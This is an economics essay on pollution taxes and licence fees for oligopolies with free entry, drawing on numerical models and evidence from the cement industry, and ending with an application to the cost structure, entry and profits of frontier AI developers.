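To use the formulas, the regulator needs to know marginal damage, the slope of demand and the best size for a firm, which depends on firms' costs. The gain from learning all this may be small. In Park and Lee's numerical example, the price is 100 − 0.7Q, where Q is total output, and marginal damage is 0.5Q. Each firm has a fixed cost of 10 and a marginal cost of 1.1 times its own output. The best policy combines a tax of about 36.7, which is below the marginal damage of 39.7, with a licence fee of 12.7, and results in between 18 and 19 firms. Without the fee, the best tax would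 attract 28 firms, but welfare would fall only from about 3,785 to 3,753 because fixed costs are low relative to the size of the market.

Park and Lee also studied what happens when the regulator misjudges the slopes of marginal damage and demand. Too few firms enter if it overestimates how quickly marginal damage rises, and too many enter if it underestimates how quickly the price falls as output grows. Errors of the same size in these directions cancel out. This result depends on the odd assumption that firms make the same mistake about demand as the regulator and do not correct it even when they lose money.

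A simpler test is to set the wrong fee in the running example, with no tax and firms that know the market. Any fee between 406 and 800 admits two firms, so a rough estimate is enough. At a fee of 900, only one firm would operate, and welfare would fall slightly, to 1,587.5. A fee of 300 would admit three firms and give welfare of about 1,472, while no fee would admit eight firms and give welfare of 800. Setting the fee too high therefore reduces welfare less than setting it too low, unless the fee exceeds 1,925 and no firm enters. Buyers would still prefer a fee that is too low, since the price is 55 with one firm and 40 with two.

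The regulator could avoid calculating the fee by auctioning two licences, since competing bidders would offer up to 800 for each. The regulator would still have to decide how many licences to sell, and it could not safely rely on the industry for advice. Park and Lee point out that existing firms gain as a group if the regulator thinks demand is steeper than it is, because the fee is then higher and fewer rivals enter. Environmental groups have a reason to exaggerate marginal damage.

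Shaffer (1995), in *Optimal Linear Taxation of Polluting Oligopolists*, proposed a tax that requires less information. It takes a percentage of each firm's sales revenue, and the best percentage does not depend on firms' cost functions. A regulator that knows marginal costs but not the slope of demand or how firms compete can instead approach the right rate in steps. However, if firms know how the regulator sets the rate, they can gain by distorting the information it uses.

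The licence fee may also need to be lower when firms are large and marginal damage rises with total emissions. In that case, a firm that pays the final rate of marginal damage on all its emissions pays for more harm than its entry causes. Spulber notes that large polluters should get a lump sum back for this reason, which reduces the net licence fee. The difference is small in Park and Lee's example, where a firm pays about 169 and adds about 165 in harm.

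Cato and Matsumura showed in *Long-Run Effects of Tax Policies in a Mixed Market* (2012) that a subsidy per unit and a licence fee together produce the best outcome in an industry that does no harm. For such an industry, Park and Lee's formulas give a subsidy of m per unit and a fee of m × q, so each firm's fee pays for its own subsidy. Cato and Matsumura also found that the best rates stay the same if one competitor is a state-owned firm that maximises welfare. But if the government uses only a fee, the fee should be lower when there is a state-owned firm, because private entrants then do less damage through business stealing.

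### Tougher competition or fewer firms

A regulator who cannot estimate a licence fee could keep the tax at marginal damage, the Pigouvian rate, and use competition policy to address the market's other distortions. According to Sugeta, Requate recommends this approach for Cournot markets with free entry, with tough competition law to make the market more competitive. Sugeta agrees about the tax, because regulators can hardly measure the curvature of demand or the output elasticity of emissions accurately enough to improve on the Pigouvian rate. But he wants the competition authority to reduce the number of firms below the free-entry level.

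These proposals conflict whenever competition policy works by adding firms. Suppose a legal barrier limits the market in the running example to two firms, with the tax at 30. Removing it would let in three more firms, which would lower the price but reduce welfare by 150. An authority that judges policy by its effect on buyers would remove the barrier, while one that gives profits equal weight would keep it.

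To apply Sugeta's argument, the authority only has to know whether entrants take sales from existing firms. This is because, when the tax equals marginal damage, closing a firm that just breaks even affects welfare only through its rivals' output.

Existing firms usually cut output when a new firm enters, an effect called business stealing. The Pigouvian rule makes this more likely if marginal damage rises with emissions, because entry then raises the tax as well as lowering the price. With five firms and a constant tax, business stealing occurs if demand curvature is below 5. The limit rises to 7.5 if each extra unit of emissions raises marginal damage by half as much as an extra unit of output lowers the price.

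This shows that the number of firms should fall, but not how far. In the running example, the best number is two, and an authority that left only one firm would lose the whole gain. Allowing mergers would not be enough by itself, because new firms would replace those that merged. The authority would also have to restrict entry, and each of the two protected firms would then make a profit of 300. Schoonbeek and de Vries recall an argument by Buchanan and Tullock (1975) that polluting industries prefer quotas to taxes because quotas help them act like a cartel. Firms would have a similar reason to lobby for entry limits, but a licence fee would take most or all of the resulting profit.

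A strict law against price fixing, however, can serve both aims. The cartel described earlier keeps the price at 70, which attracts nine firms, and welfare is 450. If the authority breaks up the cartel, the price falls to 50, only five firms remain and welfare rises to 1,250.

More intense competition could have the same effect in a market without a cartel. If a firm of a given size could keep only half its usual margin, each firm would have to sell about 14.1 units to cover its fixed costs, and only 3.7 firms would survive. Welfare would be about 1,401, almost the same as when the authority admits two firms, but the price would be 47 instead of 60. This is the strongest argument for Requate's advice. But Cournot firms already act independently, so a ban on collusion would not change their behaviour, and it is unclear which other legal measure would narrow their margins.

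### Setting the tax before or after firms enter

A single tax announced before entry works only if firms believe the government will keep it. Economists use the term "commitment" for the ability to keep to an announced policy. Suppose the government in the running example announces a tax of 30 and five firms enter. Their number is now fixed, so cutting the tax to 18, the best level, would raise welfare from 1,250 to 1,300.

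But if firms expected the cut, more of them would enter. With six firms in the market, the government would choose a tax of 20, at which each firm earns exactly its fixed cost, so the sixth firm enters. Welfare is then 1,200, which is 50 lower than it would be without the cut, whereas a surprise cut would raise welfare by 50.

Xu and Lee compare taxes set before entry with taxes set after it, in a market with one public firm, which maximises welfare, and private firms that enter freely. The price is 1 − Q, where Q is total output. Each firm's marginal cost equals its own output, and marginal damage equals Q. The table uses their formulas with F = 0.1, where the entry cost is F², so each private firm pays 0.01 to enter. Here raising a dollar of public money costs the economy exactly a dollar.

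| | Tax set before entry | Tax set after entry |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | 0.418 | 0.378 |
| Marginal damage | 0.418 | 0.459 |
| Private firms | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| Output of the public firm | 0.163 | 0.082 |
| Output of each private firm | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| Welfare | 0.188 | 0.183 |

Suppose the government sets the tax equal to marginal damage before entry, 3.1 private firms enter, and the government then reconsiders the tax. The number of firms no longer depends on the tax, but they still restrict output, so the government would prefer a tax of about 0.338. Each private firm would then make a profit of about 0.0075, three quarters of its entry cost.

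Firms that foresee this profit keep entering until it disappears. Each entrant weakens market power a little, so the government has less reason to keep the tax low, and the tax it would choose rises to 0.378 once 4.6 firms have entered. The public firm takes the harm into account and halves its output as private production grows, but total emissions still increase.

Welfare is about 3% lower when the government cannot commit. Xu and Lee show that commitment never reduces welfare in their model, because a government that can commit could always announce in advance the rate it would otherwise choose later. They associate commitment with a government that sets its tax before opening a market to private firms. Lobbying, budget problems and changes in technology make later revisions more likely.

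The gap between the two tax rates shrinks from 0.041 to 0.023 if raising a dollar of public money costs the economy $1.20, and it disappears at $1.50. Above $1.50, the government values the revenue enough to set a higher tax after entry than before it, and fewer private firms enter. The tax set after entry can exceed marginal damage if entry is also expensive. Long and Soubeyran cite American estimates of $1.17 to $1.56 for the cost of raising a dollar, a range mostly below $1.50.

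To deter a rival with a high tax, the government must also be able to commit to that tax. In Schoonbeek and de Vries's example with marginal damage of 1.40, the government would want a tax of only 0.43 once the rival had entered. The rival would expect to earn 2.21 at that rate, so it would enter even if the government threatened a tax of 1.33.

A licence fee paid on entry avoids the problem with the tax. If the fee has limited the running example to two firms, the best tax after entry is zero, the same rate the government would have announced beforehand. The fee can be lower when firms know that the government will adjust the tax. A third firm would expect its entry to raise the tax from zero to 10, which would leave it 300 after its fixed cost. Any fee above 300 would therefore keep it out, whereas the fee would have to be above 406 if the tax stayed at zero.

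## Evidence from cement and other polluting industries

Cement is closer to the running example than most real products are. Every plant makes it to the same specification, so buyers care little about who made it. Each plant needs an enormous kiln, which makes its fixed cost high. Cement is also heavy and cheap, so plants sell mostly to nearby buyers, and only a few firms compete in any one region.

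*The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan 2012) studies how American environmental law affected entry into regional cement markets. Shipping a ton of cement cost about $6 within 50 miles of the plant and $26 beyond 500 miles, compared with an average price of $67. The median regional market had four firms.

### The cost of entry after 1990

In 1990, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require large polluters to obtain operating permits. Anyone building a new cement plant also had to pay for studies of its effect on local air and water. Industry sources put this extra cost at $5 million to $10 million per plant. The new emission limits came 12 years later, so at first the law made it more expensive to open a plant but not to make a ton of cement.

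Ryan used prices and sales in 27 regional markets and the capacity of every American plant from 1980 to the late 1990s. He counted 15 entries before 1990 and four afterwards, while exits fell from 51 to six. To infer the cost of entry, he built a model in which firms decide each year whether to enter, leave or change their capacity, and then compete in quantities up to that capacity. He first estimated how firms behaved, then searched for the costs that would make this behaviour the most profitable.

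Ryan found that the average cost of entry rose by 22%, from about $183 million to $223 million, with no significant change in production costs. The $40 million increase is several times the industry's own figure. His method compares the years before and after 1990, so anything else that discouraged new plants in the 1990s would also look like a higher cost of entry if the model leaves it out.

Ryan then simulated 200 years of a typical market that starts with two established firms and two potential entrants. The market has four firms for about 132 of those years at the old cost of entry, but for only 78 at the new cost. The average price rises from $66.80 to $68.40. Buyers lose about $63 million in present value, and total surplus falls by $30 million. The larger of the two established firms gains $33 million, so a regulator who counted only the cost of permits would wrongly conclude that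 the law hurt that firm.

The loss across all 27 markets totals about $810 million, with a standard error of $486 million, so the true loss could be close to zero. Ryan's upper figure of $3.2 billion assumes that every market starts with no plants, and he gives it little weight as a national estimate.

Neither figure includes the benefit of cleaner air. In the simulation, firms in the typical market make about 108,000 fewer tons of cement a year, and making a ton of cement releases close to a ton of carbon dioxide. If the reduction were the same every year and imports did not replace the missing cement, the benefit of lower emissions would offset the $30 million loss at a value of roughly $30 per ton of carbon dioxide.

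### Carbon prices for cement

Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2016), in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, extended the model to carbon dioxide. They added imports and different types of kiln, and used data up to 2006. They tested carbon prices of $5 to $65 a ton, at first setting the price equal to the harm. These are large charges for this industry, since a price of $20 would raise the variable cost of cement by about half. They compared four policies:

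1. Firms buy all their permits at auction, which has the same effect in the model as a carbon tax.
2. Firms get free permits for about half of their past emissions, but lose them if they close or shed capacity.
3. Firms get free permits in proportion to what they currently produce.
4. Firms buy their permits at auction, and importers pay an equal tax on the carbon in foreign cement.

Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?*, a summary of the published article, reports that all four policies reduce welfare when emissions do less than $40 of harm a ton. At $30 a ton, auctioned permits cost society $18 billion. The tax on imports and permits tied to output begin to raise welfare above $40, but permits tied to past emissions reduce it until the harm reaches about $60. In the working-paper version, Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2013), auctioned permits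 reduce welfare at every price up to $65.

A carbon price can still raise welfare if it is well below the harm. The next table uses the working paper's results for harm of $55 a ton. Welfare changes are present values in billions of dollars.

| Policy | Best national carbon price | Welfare change at the best price | Welfare change at a price of $55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auctioned permits | $10 | +2.8 | −14.2 |
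| Free permits for past emissions | $21 | +3.3 | −5.4 |
| Free permits for current output | $50 | +3.0 | +2.9 |
| Auctioned permits with a tax on imports | $25 | +10.4 | +5.7 |

Giving firms free permits in proportion to their current output works well when the permit price is close to the harm from emissions, because the free permits refund most of what a firm pays. The firm still gains from cutting emissions per ton of cement, but has much less reason to cut production.

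Market power and imports both lower the best carbon tax, and comparing inland and coastal markets helps separate their effects. In the published results for harm of $45, the best tax is $15 inland, where foreign cement hardly competes, so most of the $30 gap between the tax and the harm must come from the domestic market. On the coast, the best tax is only $5, because foreign producers replace part of the lost output and emit carbon dioxide themselves. Taxing imports as well raises the best coastal tax to $25. Imports therefore account for about half of the $40 coastal gap. The remaining $20 is smaller than the inland gap because coastal markets tend to be more competitive.

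These results support Buchanan's warning that taxing polluters with market power can reduce welfare. Oates and Strassmann argued in 1984 that the gains from a full Pigouvian tax would usually far exceed such losses, but in this model they do so only when pollution is very harmful or the tax is combined with another policy. The model probably overstates the losses because it does not let firms switch fuel or capture carbon. It also assumes that every extra ton of imports is newly made, although foreign producers might divert cement from other customers.

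### Why the best price is below the harm

Ryan did not estimate a best tax. Fowlie and colleagues did, and found that it is below marginal damage. Their model could hardly have shown the opposite, because it assumes that a 1% rise in price always reduces sales by the same percentage. That makes the demand curve convex, and under convex demand the free-entry rule, t = d − m × ε/2, puts the best tax, t, below marginal damage, d. The results therefore don't show whether real demand for cement is concave enough to justify a tax above marginal damage.

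The next table applies the earlier rules to a cement market with four equal firms and no imports. Marginal cost is $40 a ton, and each ton of cement causes $45 of harm. In the last column, fixed costs are set so that four firms enter at the best tax.

| Price elasticity of demand | Curvature (ε) | Best tax with four firms fixed | Best tax with free entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.33 | $38 | $40 |
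| 2 | 1.5 | $34 | $37 |
| 0.8 | 2.25 | $18 | $16 |

The elasticity in the first row is close to Ryan's preferred estimate, the second to that of Fowlie and colleagues, and the third to an older estimate by Jans and Rosenbaum. Ryan's own estimates range from about 0.15 to 3.2, depending on which other influences on demand he includes. He rejected the low ones partly because they implied that a modern plant would cost several billion dollars. When the elasticity is below 1, curvature exceeds 2, and free entry lowers the best tax instead of raising it.

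With an elasticity of 2, the simple rules give $34 to $37, more than twice the $15 that Fowlie and colleagues calculated for inland markets. Capacity seems to explain much of the difference. Kilns run close to their limit, so a firm that cannot change its capacity keeps producing and pays a modest tax out of its profits. With capacity fixed, Fowlie and colleagues found that a carbon price of $21 hardly affects welfare when the harm is also $21. When firms can shrink or close their plants, the same price reduces welfare by about $19 billion, because output falls and the surviving firms have more market power.

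Free permits for past emissions reward firms for keeping capacity, and with harm of $55 they raise the optimal inland carbon price from $21 to $50. In this model, then, lost capacity lowers the optimal tax more than firms with unchanged capacity do by restricting output.

Closing a plant also saves less than the free-entry rule implies, because the rule counts the firm's whole fixed cost as a saving. A firm cannot recover most of what it spent to build an old kiln, and Ryan estimates that the typical firm would have to pay more than $50 million to shut down. Where the fixed cost is already spent, the lost output is a reason for a lower tax, as it is when the number of firms is fixed.

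### Whether cement has too many plants

The theorem on excess entry requires new firms to take sales from existing ones, as they do in Ryan's simulation. The higher cost of entry reduces the average number of firms by about 9%, from 3.6 to 3.3, but output by only about 4%, so the remaining firms replace more than half of what a missing firm would have sold.

Profits also look roughly as they would under free entry. Ryan estimates that firms keep 39% of the price after variable costs, or about $23 a ton. Earned every year and discounted at the rate in his model, that margin is worth a little over $200 per ton of annual output, while a ton of capacity costs about $230 to build. Much of the margin that looks like market power therefore covers the cost of building kilns.

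Ryan's finding that costlier entry reduced welfare does not show that cement had too few plants. The extra cost included environmental studies, which use up skilled labour, whereas a licence fee transfers money to the government. If both potential entrants eventually built plants, extra costs worth $15 million each in present value would account for the whole loss of $30 million in the typical market. A licence fee that deterred entry to the same extent might have raised welfare.

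At a carbon price of $55, free permits that firms lose when they close cut the welfare loss from $14.2 billion to $5.4 billion. This result is harder to reconcile with excess entry. Such permits are the reverse of a licence fee because they pay firms to stay, which should reduce welfare if there are too many plants. Part of the reason they help is that they reward capacity, which firms with market power hold too low, as well as staying open. On the coast, they also keep out foreign cement.

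The theorem assumes that all firms are identical, so it omits another advantage of new plants, which is their lower emissions. The oldest type of kiln emits 1.16 tons of carbon dioxide for each ton of clinker, the material that plants grind into cement, while the newest emits 0.81. If harm is $45 per ton of carbon dioxide and firms pay no carbon price, each ton of clinker production that shifts from the oldest type to the newest avoids about $16 of harm. Business stealing then has some benefit, and a rule that makes only new plants more expensive protects the dirtiest plants from cleaner competitors.

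The evidence for excess entry in cement is therefore mixed. New plants take sales from old ones, but neither study calculated the best number of plants. Entry has also been rare, with Fowlie and colleagues counting 12 new plants and 51 closures in 25 years. In such an industry, how a tax affects closures and investment matters more than how it affects entry.

### Cleaner technology and other industries

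A high carbon price is easier to justify when firms can invest in cleaner production. Schoch (2026), in *Climate Policy, Industry Concentration and Technology Adoption*, estimated a model of the French cement industry in which firms can reduce emissions by changing fuel, replacing some limestone with clay or capturing carbon. If emissions cause €125 of harm per ton, the best carbon price is €100 per ton. Ignoring investment in the analysis would give a price of €75, and setting that price would reduce welfare by about 1.6%.

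The gap between the best price and the harm is therefore a fifth of the harm, compared with two thirds in inland American markets. The two figures are not directly comparable, because firms in Schoch's model choose how much to invest in clean technology but not whether to enter or leave the market. The model shows what this investment adds to the case for a higher tax, but not what entry adds.

Market power can also delay investment. Hoarau and Ponssard (2025), in *Imperfect Competition and the Adoption of Clean Technology*, modelled five cement firms deciding when to install carbon capture. Without a subsidy, the firms would adopt it in 2042, although 2030 would be best for society. A subsidy covering 70% of the fixed cost would bring adoption forward to 2030. A subsidy on profits that changes over time would do the same. It would be equivalent to only 20% of that amount, but the regulator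 would need to know more. If a regulator can offer neither subsidy, the delay is a reason not to set the carbon tax too far below the harm from emissions.

A single tax rate will also suit some firms better than others. *Pollution Taxes as a Second-Best* (Song, Xia and Zhang, 2023) examined changes in emission taxes on Chinese cement between 2011 and 2018 and found that firms' responses varied widely. Local differences in market power and in the cost and benefit of cutting emissions can all cause a tax to reduce emissions by more or less than the optimal amount.

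Outside cement, estimates that include entry are scarce. Fowlie and colleagues note that little work had applied dynamic industry models to the long-run effects of environmental regulation, and cite a 2009 review by Millimet, Roy and Sengupta, who saw a "striking gap" in research on such regulation.

Menzilcioğlu (2025), in *Taxing Carbon, Not Competition*, covers the five most carbon-intensive sectors of the American economy, but keeps the number of firms in each fixed. The best output tax is below marginal damage and falls as competition weakens. Charging firms with market power the full damage leaves welfare lower than having no tax. The largest welfare loss among the policies tested comes from applying the rate meant for an oligopoly to competitive firms, which can subsidize firms that already produce too much.

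## Fixed costs, entry and pricing in frontier AI

Like cement makers, developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, pay large fixed costs before they sell anything, and a few of them make most of the sales. But engineering largely determines what a kiln costs, while an AI developer chooses how much to spend on research. That choice affects how many firms the market can support and how they respond to a tax.

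### The cost of research and the cost of serving users

A developer uses computing power, or compute, first to train a model on thousands of specialised chips and then to run it to answer users' requests. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so it belongs in the fixed cost, F. The cost of answering requests rises with use and corresponds to the marginal cost, c.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this as a large upfront investment followed by small costs per query. Those small costs add up, however. Zhao (2026), in *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿*, gives OpenAI's audited figures, which the Financial Times obtained. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compiled figures for Anthropic from press reports and for two Chinese developers from their share prospectuses. All amounts below are in millions of dollars.

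| Developer | Period | Revenue | Cost of serving users | Research | Research per dollar of serving cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | 13,000 | 7,500 | 19,200 | 2.6 |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 4,500 | 2,700 | 4,100 | 1.5 |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | 53 | 38 | 142 | 3.7 |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | 27 | 9 | 183 | 20 |

OpenAI's research figure includes salaries, while the others cover only compute, so the ratios are not strictly comparable. Still, all four companies spent more on research than on serving users, and three spent more than half of their revenue on serving them.

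Most research compute goes to experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs for released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute, so roughly $4.5 billion went to trying out ideas, generating training data and training unreleased models.

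These costs also recur, because a model soon becomes outdated. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. A kiln can run for decades, but a developer that stopped doing research would probably lose its customers within a year or two.

### Entrants, exits and acquisitions

INET's *Neural network effects*, which summarises work by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, reports that at least 14 companies were competing in frontier models in October 2024. A separate summary, *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, mentions an entrant that reached the top within 17 months, so entry was possible at that time.

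Few companies today have the compute to lead. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI as the five developers with the most compute. Chinese companies compete with them on capability but have much smaller sales. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

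Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained model and anyone with enough chips can run it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on a general capability index and by six to seven months in cybersecurity.

Some developers have stopped competing at the frontier without closing. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up with its own large model, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license the start-up's technology. Google made a similar deal with the founders of Character.AI that year. Such a deal removes a competitor much as a merger does, and it rewards founders for having entered.

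Buyout prices can be very high. The Information reported that SpaceX had an option to buy Cursor, which makes a coding tool, for $60 billion. That is about 22 times Cursor's annualised revenue of $2.7 billion, and in the quarter ending in January Cursor spent more on serving customers than it charged them. The prospect of such a price could attract entrants who never expect to cover their costs from sales, like the founders hoping for a buyout in the earlier example, though a single case can't show how common this motive is.

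### When firms choose their fixed costs

In the running example, a larger market can support more firms because each firm's fixed cost stays at 100. In *Industrial Structure and the Nature of Innovative Activity*, Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) let firms choose how much to spend on research that lowers their production costs. A larger market then makes research more valuable, because a saving on each unit applies to more units.

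Suppose that buyers spend a fixed total on the product, that firms compete as in Cournot's model and that research is their only fixed cost. Let α be the percentage fall in marginal cost when a firm's research spending, R, rises by 1%. A firm keeps adding to its research until another dollar saves only a dollar in production, so

R = α × c × q

Under free entry, the margins a firm earns just cover its research, so m × q = R, and therefore m = αc. When buyers' total spending is fixed, Cournot competition makes each firm's margin a fraction 1/n of the price. Combining these conditions gives

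n = 1 + 1/α

Market size does not appear in the formula, so if α is 0.25, five firms enter whether buyers spend 1,000 or 1,000,000.

| Market | Firms | Research per firm | Total research | Marginal cost | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers spend 1,000 | 5 | 40 | 200 | 10.0 | 12.5 |
| Buyers spend 2,000 | 5 | 80 | 400 | 8.4 | 10.5 |
| Buyers spend 1,000, with a tax of 2.7 per unit | 6 | 28 | 167 | 11.0 | 16.4 |

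When the market doubles, each firm doubles its research and no new firm can break even. If the fixed cost had stayed at 40, the number of firms would have risen to seven.

The waste from free entry then takes a different form, with too many research programmes and too little spent on each. Each of the five firms spends 40 on the same cost reduction, so the industry spends 200 on what one firm could achieve with 40. A planner that could share discoveries and set the price at marginal cost would run one research programme, spend 250 on it and bring marginal cost down to about 6.3.

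John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) extended this reasoning to advertising and product quality and tested it on food and drink industries in six countries. Larger markets could support many small firms when the product was plain, such as salt or sugar. In industries with heavy advertising, a few firms held a large share even in the largest markets because they had raised their advertising spending as the market grew.

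OpenAI's accounts fit this pattern. Its revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13 billion in 2025, and its research spending rose from $7.8 billion to $19.2 billion. But one company over two years is weak evidence, and Sutton's argument works best when a better product costs little more to supply, which may not be true of AI. Sacra's investor research report *Anthropic* lists a price of $10 per million output tokens (words or word fragments) for the Sonnet 5.5 model and $50 for the more capable Fable 5.1. If that difference partly reflects serving costs, buyers with simple tasks have a reason to choose the cheaper model, so firms that spend less on research can still attract customers.

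*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) presents scenarios in which a frontier training run costs $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030, while building on open models to match an earlier generation costs about $5 million. Frontier developers would then recover their research costs from the minority of buyers who need the best model. Such a market could have a few firms at the frontier and almost free entry below it.

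### A pollution tax and the research budget

The last row of the table adds a tax of 2.7 per unit. Firms sell less, so they gain less from research that lowers the cost of each unit, and each cuts its research spending from 40 to 28. This lower fixed cost allows a sixth firm to enter. If the fixed cost had stayed at 40, there would still be five firms.

The general rule for free entry still holds, because each firm already does research up to the point where another dollar saves only a dollar. A small change in research therefore has no further effect on welfare. But output per firm falls faster than it would with a given fixed cost, from 16 units to about 10. With a given fixed cost, the best tax in this market would be d − m. When firms choose their research, it is

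t = d − m × (2 + 2α)/(1 + 2α)

When α is 0.25, the best tax equals marginal damage minus five thirds of the margin. If marginal damage is 7.3, the best tax is about 2.7, compared with 3.8 if each firm's fixed cost were always 40.

Peretto (2006), in *Effluent taxes, market structure*, finds the same response in a model of long-run growth. Firms in the model sell different products and do two kinds of research, one to lower costs and the other to lower emissions. Introducing a flat tax per unit of emissions leads to more firms, each with a smaller research budget, which it must now divide between the two aims. Productivity grows more slowly, emissions per unit of output fall, and buyers have more products to choose from.

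In his model, the level of a flat tax has no long-run effect on growth or the number of firms. Firms facing a higher rate cut emissions further, until the tax adds the same percentage to their production costs as a lower rate would. The best policy adjusts the rate as technology changes, to keep that percentage at the level that reflects how much people value a cleaner environment. It also includes a separate tax on entry if pollution is more sensitive to the number of firms than to emissions per firm, or a subsidy for entry if it is less sensitive.

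Peretto built his model so that growth and the number of firms would be optimal without pollution. His entry tax therefore corrects only for the harm from pollution, not for business stealing. An industry with excess entry would need a higher entry tax.

### Duplicated research and shared knowledge

AI firms learn a lot from their rivals, whereas the calculation of waste assumed that they learn nothing. Researchers publish papers and change jobs, and competitors can study a released model or train their own models on its answers. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models for such training.

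An entrant is more valuable to society when other firms learn from it without paying, which economists call a knowledge spillover. In the running example with a tax of 30, the fifth firm lowers welfare by 78, but that loss would disappear if its discoveries reduced every firm's marginal cost from 10 to about 8.7. Because an entrant receives nothing for what its rivals learn, free entry can bring in too few firms when spillovers are large enough.

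This argument supports entry by firms that discover something. A firm that copies an existing model takes sales from rivals and teaches them little. But copying is cheap, so the copier wastes little on fixed costs, and its lower prices help buyers. Copying harms society later if frontier developers cut their research because others will soon offer the results for less.

So far there is little sign of that. If customers moved to open-weight models as soon as those models caught up, OpenAI would have had about four months to recover the cost of each advance. In 2025 its revenue exceeded its serving costs by about $5.5 billion, or $1.8 billion per four months, and it spent more than $18 billion on research over the year. Either many customers stay with a developer after others have caught up, or investors expect a far larger market.

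Measuring spillovers is harder than showing that they exist. A company that learns from leaders should need fewer experiments, so final training runs should make up a larger share of its research spending. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai barely does, and excluding its video models, MiniMax's share could be about 12%, close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question.

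Developers also decide how much others can learn from them. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), Xu, Wang and colleagues model a developer that chooses both its price and how open to make its model. Openness lowers customers' cost of adapting the model, but it can also make rival models easier to use. The researchers advise policymakers to expect developers to respond to a policy by changing their openness as well as their prices. A tax could therefore reduce spillovers even if it left the number of firms unchanged.

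Duplication also has some value, because when nobody knows which approach will work, five teams trying different ones are more likely to succeed than one team. The waste comes from repeating an experiment that a competitor has already run and kept secret. No developer publishes enough about its experiments for an outsider to estimate how often this happens.

### Whether expected profits are close to zero

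Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. The zero-profit condition concerns what a firm expects to earn over its whole life, after the cost of entry, so a quarterly loss of only about 3% of revenue does not show that the condition holds.

Anthropic's unusual costs in that quarter included about $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The company attributed the loss mainly to compute bought on short-term contracts, which costs much more than compute under its long-term deals. It had made an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter.

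Timing matters more, because accountants record research as a cost when the company pays for it, although the resulting models earn money later. In 2025 Anthropic's revenue exceeded its serving costs by $1.8 billion, but it spent $4.1 billion on research compute. Sacra puts Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion. If the company kept 40% of that after serving costs, as it did in 2025, it would have about $13 billion, more than three times what it spent on research compute the previous year. It still reported an operating loss for the nine months, largely because it was already paying for the next models.

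Net losses are even less informative. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports a loss of about $38.5 billion for OpenAI. Most of it came from an accounting charge for the increased value of investors' claims on the company. Zhao puts the loss at about $8 billion without this and other non-cash items.

Share prices are a better guide to expected profits. If investors expected a company only to break even, it would be worth about as much as they had put into it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives an anticipated stock-market value of $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion, more than twelve times that amount. Investors could be wrong, but they clearly expected Anthropic to do better than break even.

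That does not rule out free entry, because investors valued Anthropic after it had succeeded, whereas founders decide whether to enter before they know the outcome. A productive oil well earns far more than it cost to drill, even if drilling as a whole only breaks even after counting the dry wells. A proper test of the free-entry condition would add up the gains and losses of every company that tried to build a frontier model, including those that gave up.

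The smaller developers were losing money. MiniMax's expenses in the first nine months of 2025 were about six times its revenue, and Z.ai's in the first half were almost twelve times. Both still went public in January 2026, so investors evidently expected later profits from them too. The evidence points to large expected profits for the leaders but doesn't show whether the next entrant would be profitable. An emission tax rule that assumes zero profits would therefore fit today's leaders poorly.

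### Whether scarce inputs keep entrants out

High profits can persist if new firms cannot get what they need to compete. The number of firms would then be fixed in practice, so the regulator should again subtract the effect of the whole margin from marginal damage.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* reports that the five best-resourced developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, so a new developer does not have to build its own data centres. Because chips are scarce, it must outbid other users, which raises its costs but does not make entry impossible.

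Financing has been easier to find than one might expect. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that investors committed to Anthropic's expansion, which the company announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders still wanted protection. Most of the debt for chips paid 5.75% and was backed by Broadcom, which helps make them. A smaller part, which had no such backing and would be repaid last in a default, paid 8.5%. A start-up with no revenue and no supplier to guarantee its payments would find it much harder to borrow on this scale.

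Sites with enough electricity are harder to replace, because a developer needs a large power connection, permits and a builder in the same place. Anthropic's supplier Fluidstack worked with several companies that already controlled such sites. An entrant would have to wait for a new connection or rent from a company that already has one.

There is less data on skilled researchers than on any other input. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI earns about $6.5 million in revenue per employee and Anthropic about $14 million, so both can pay a lot to keep the people an entrant would need. But researchers can also leave to start their own companies, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

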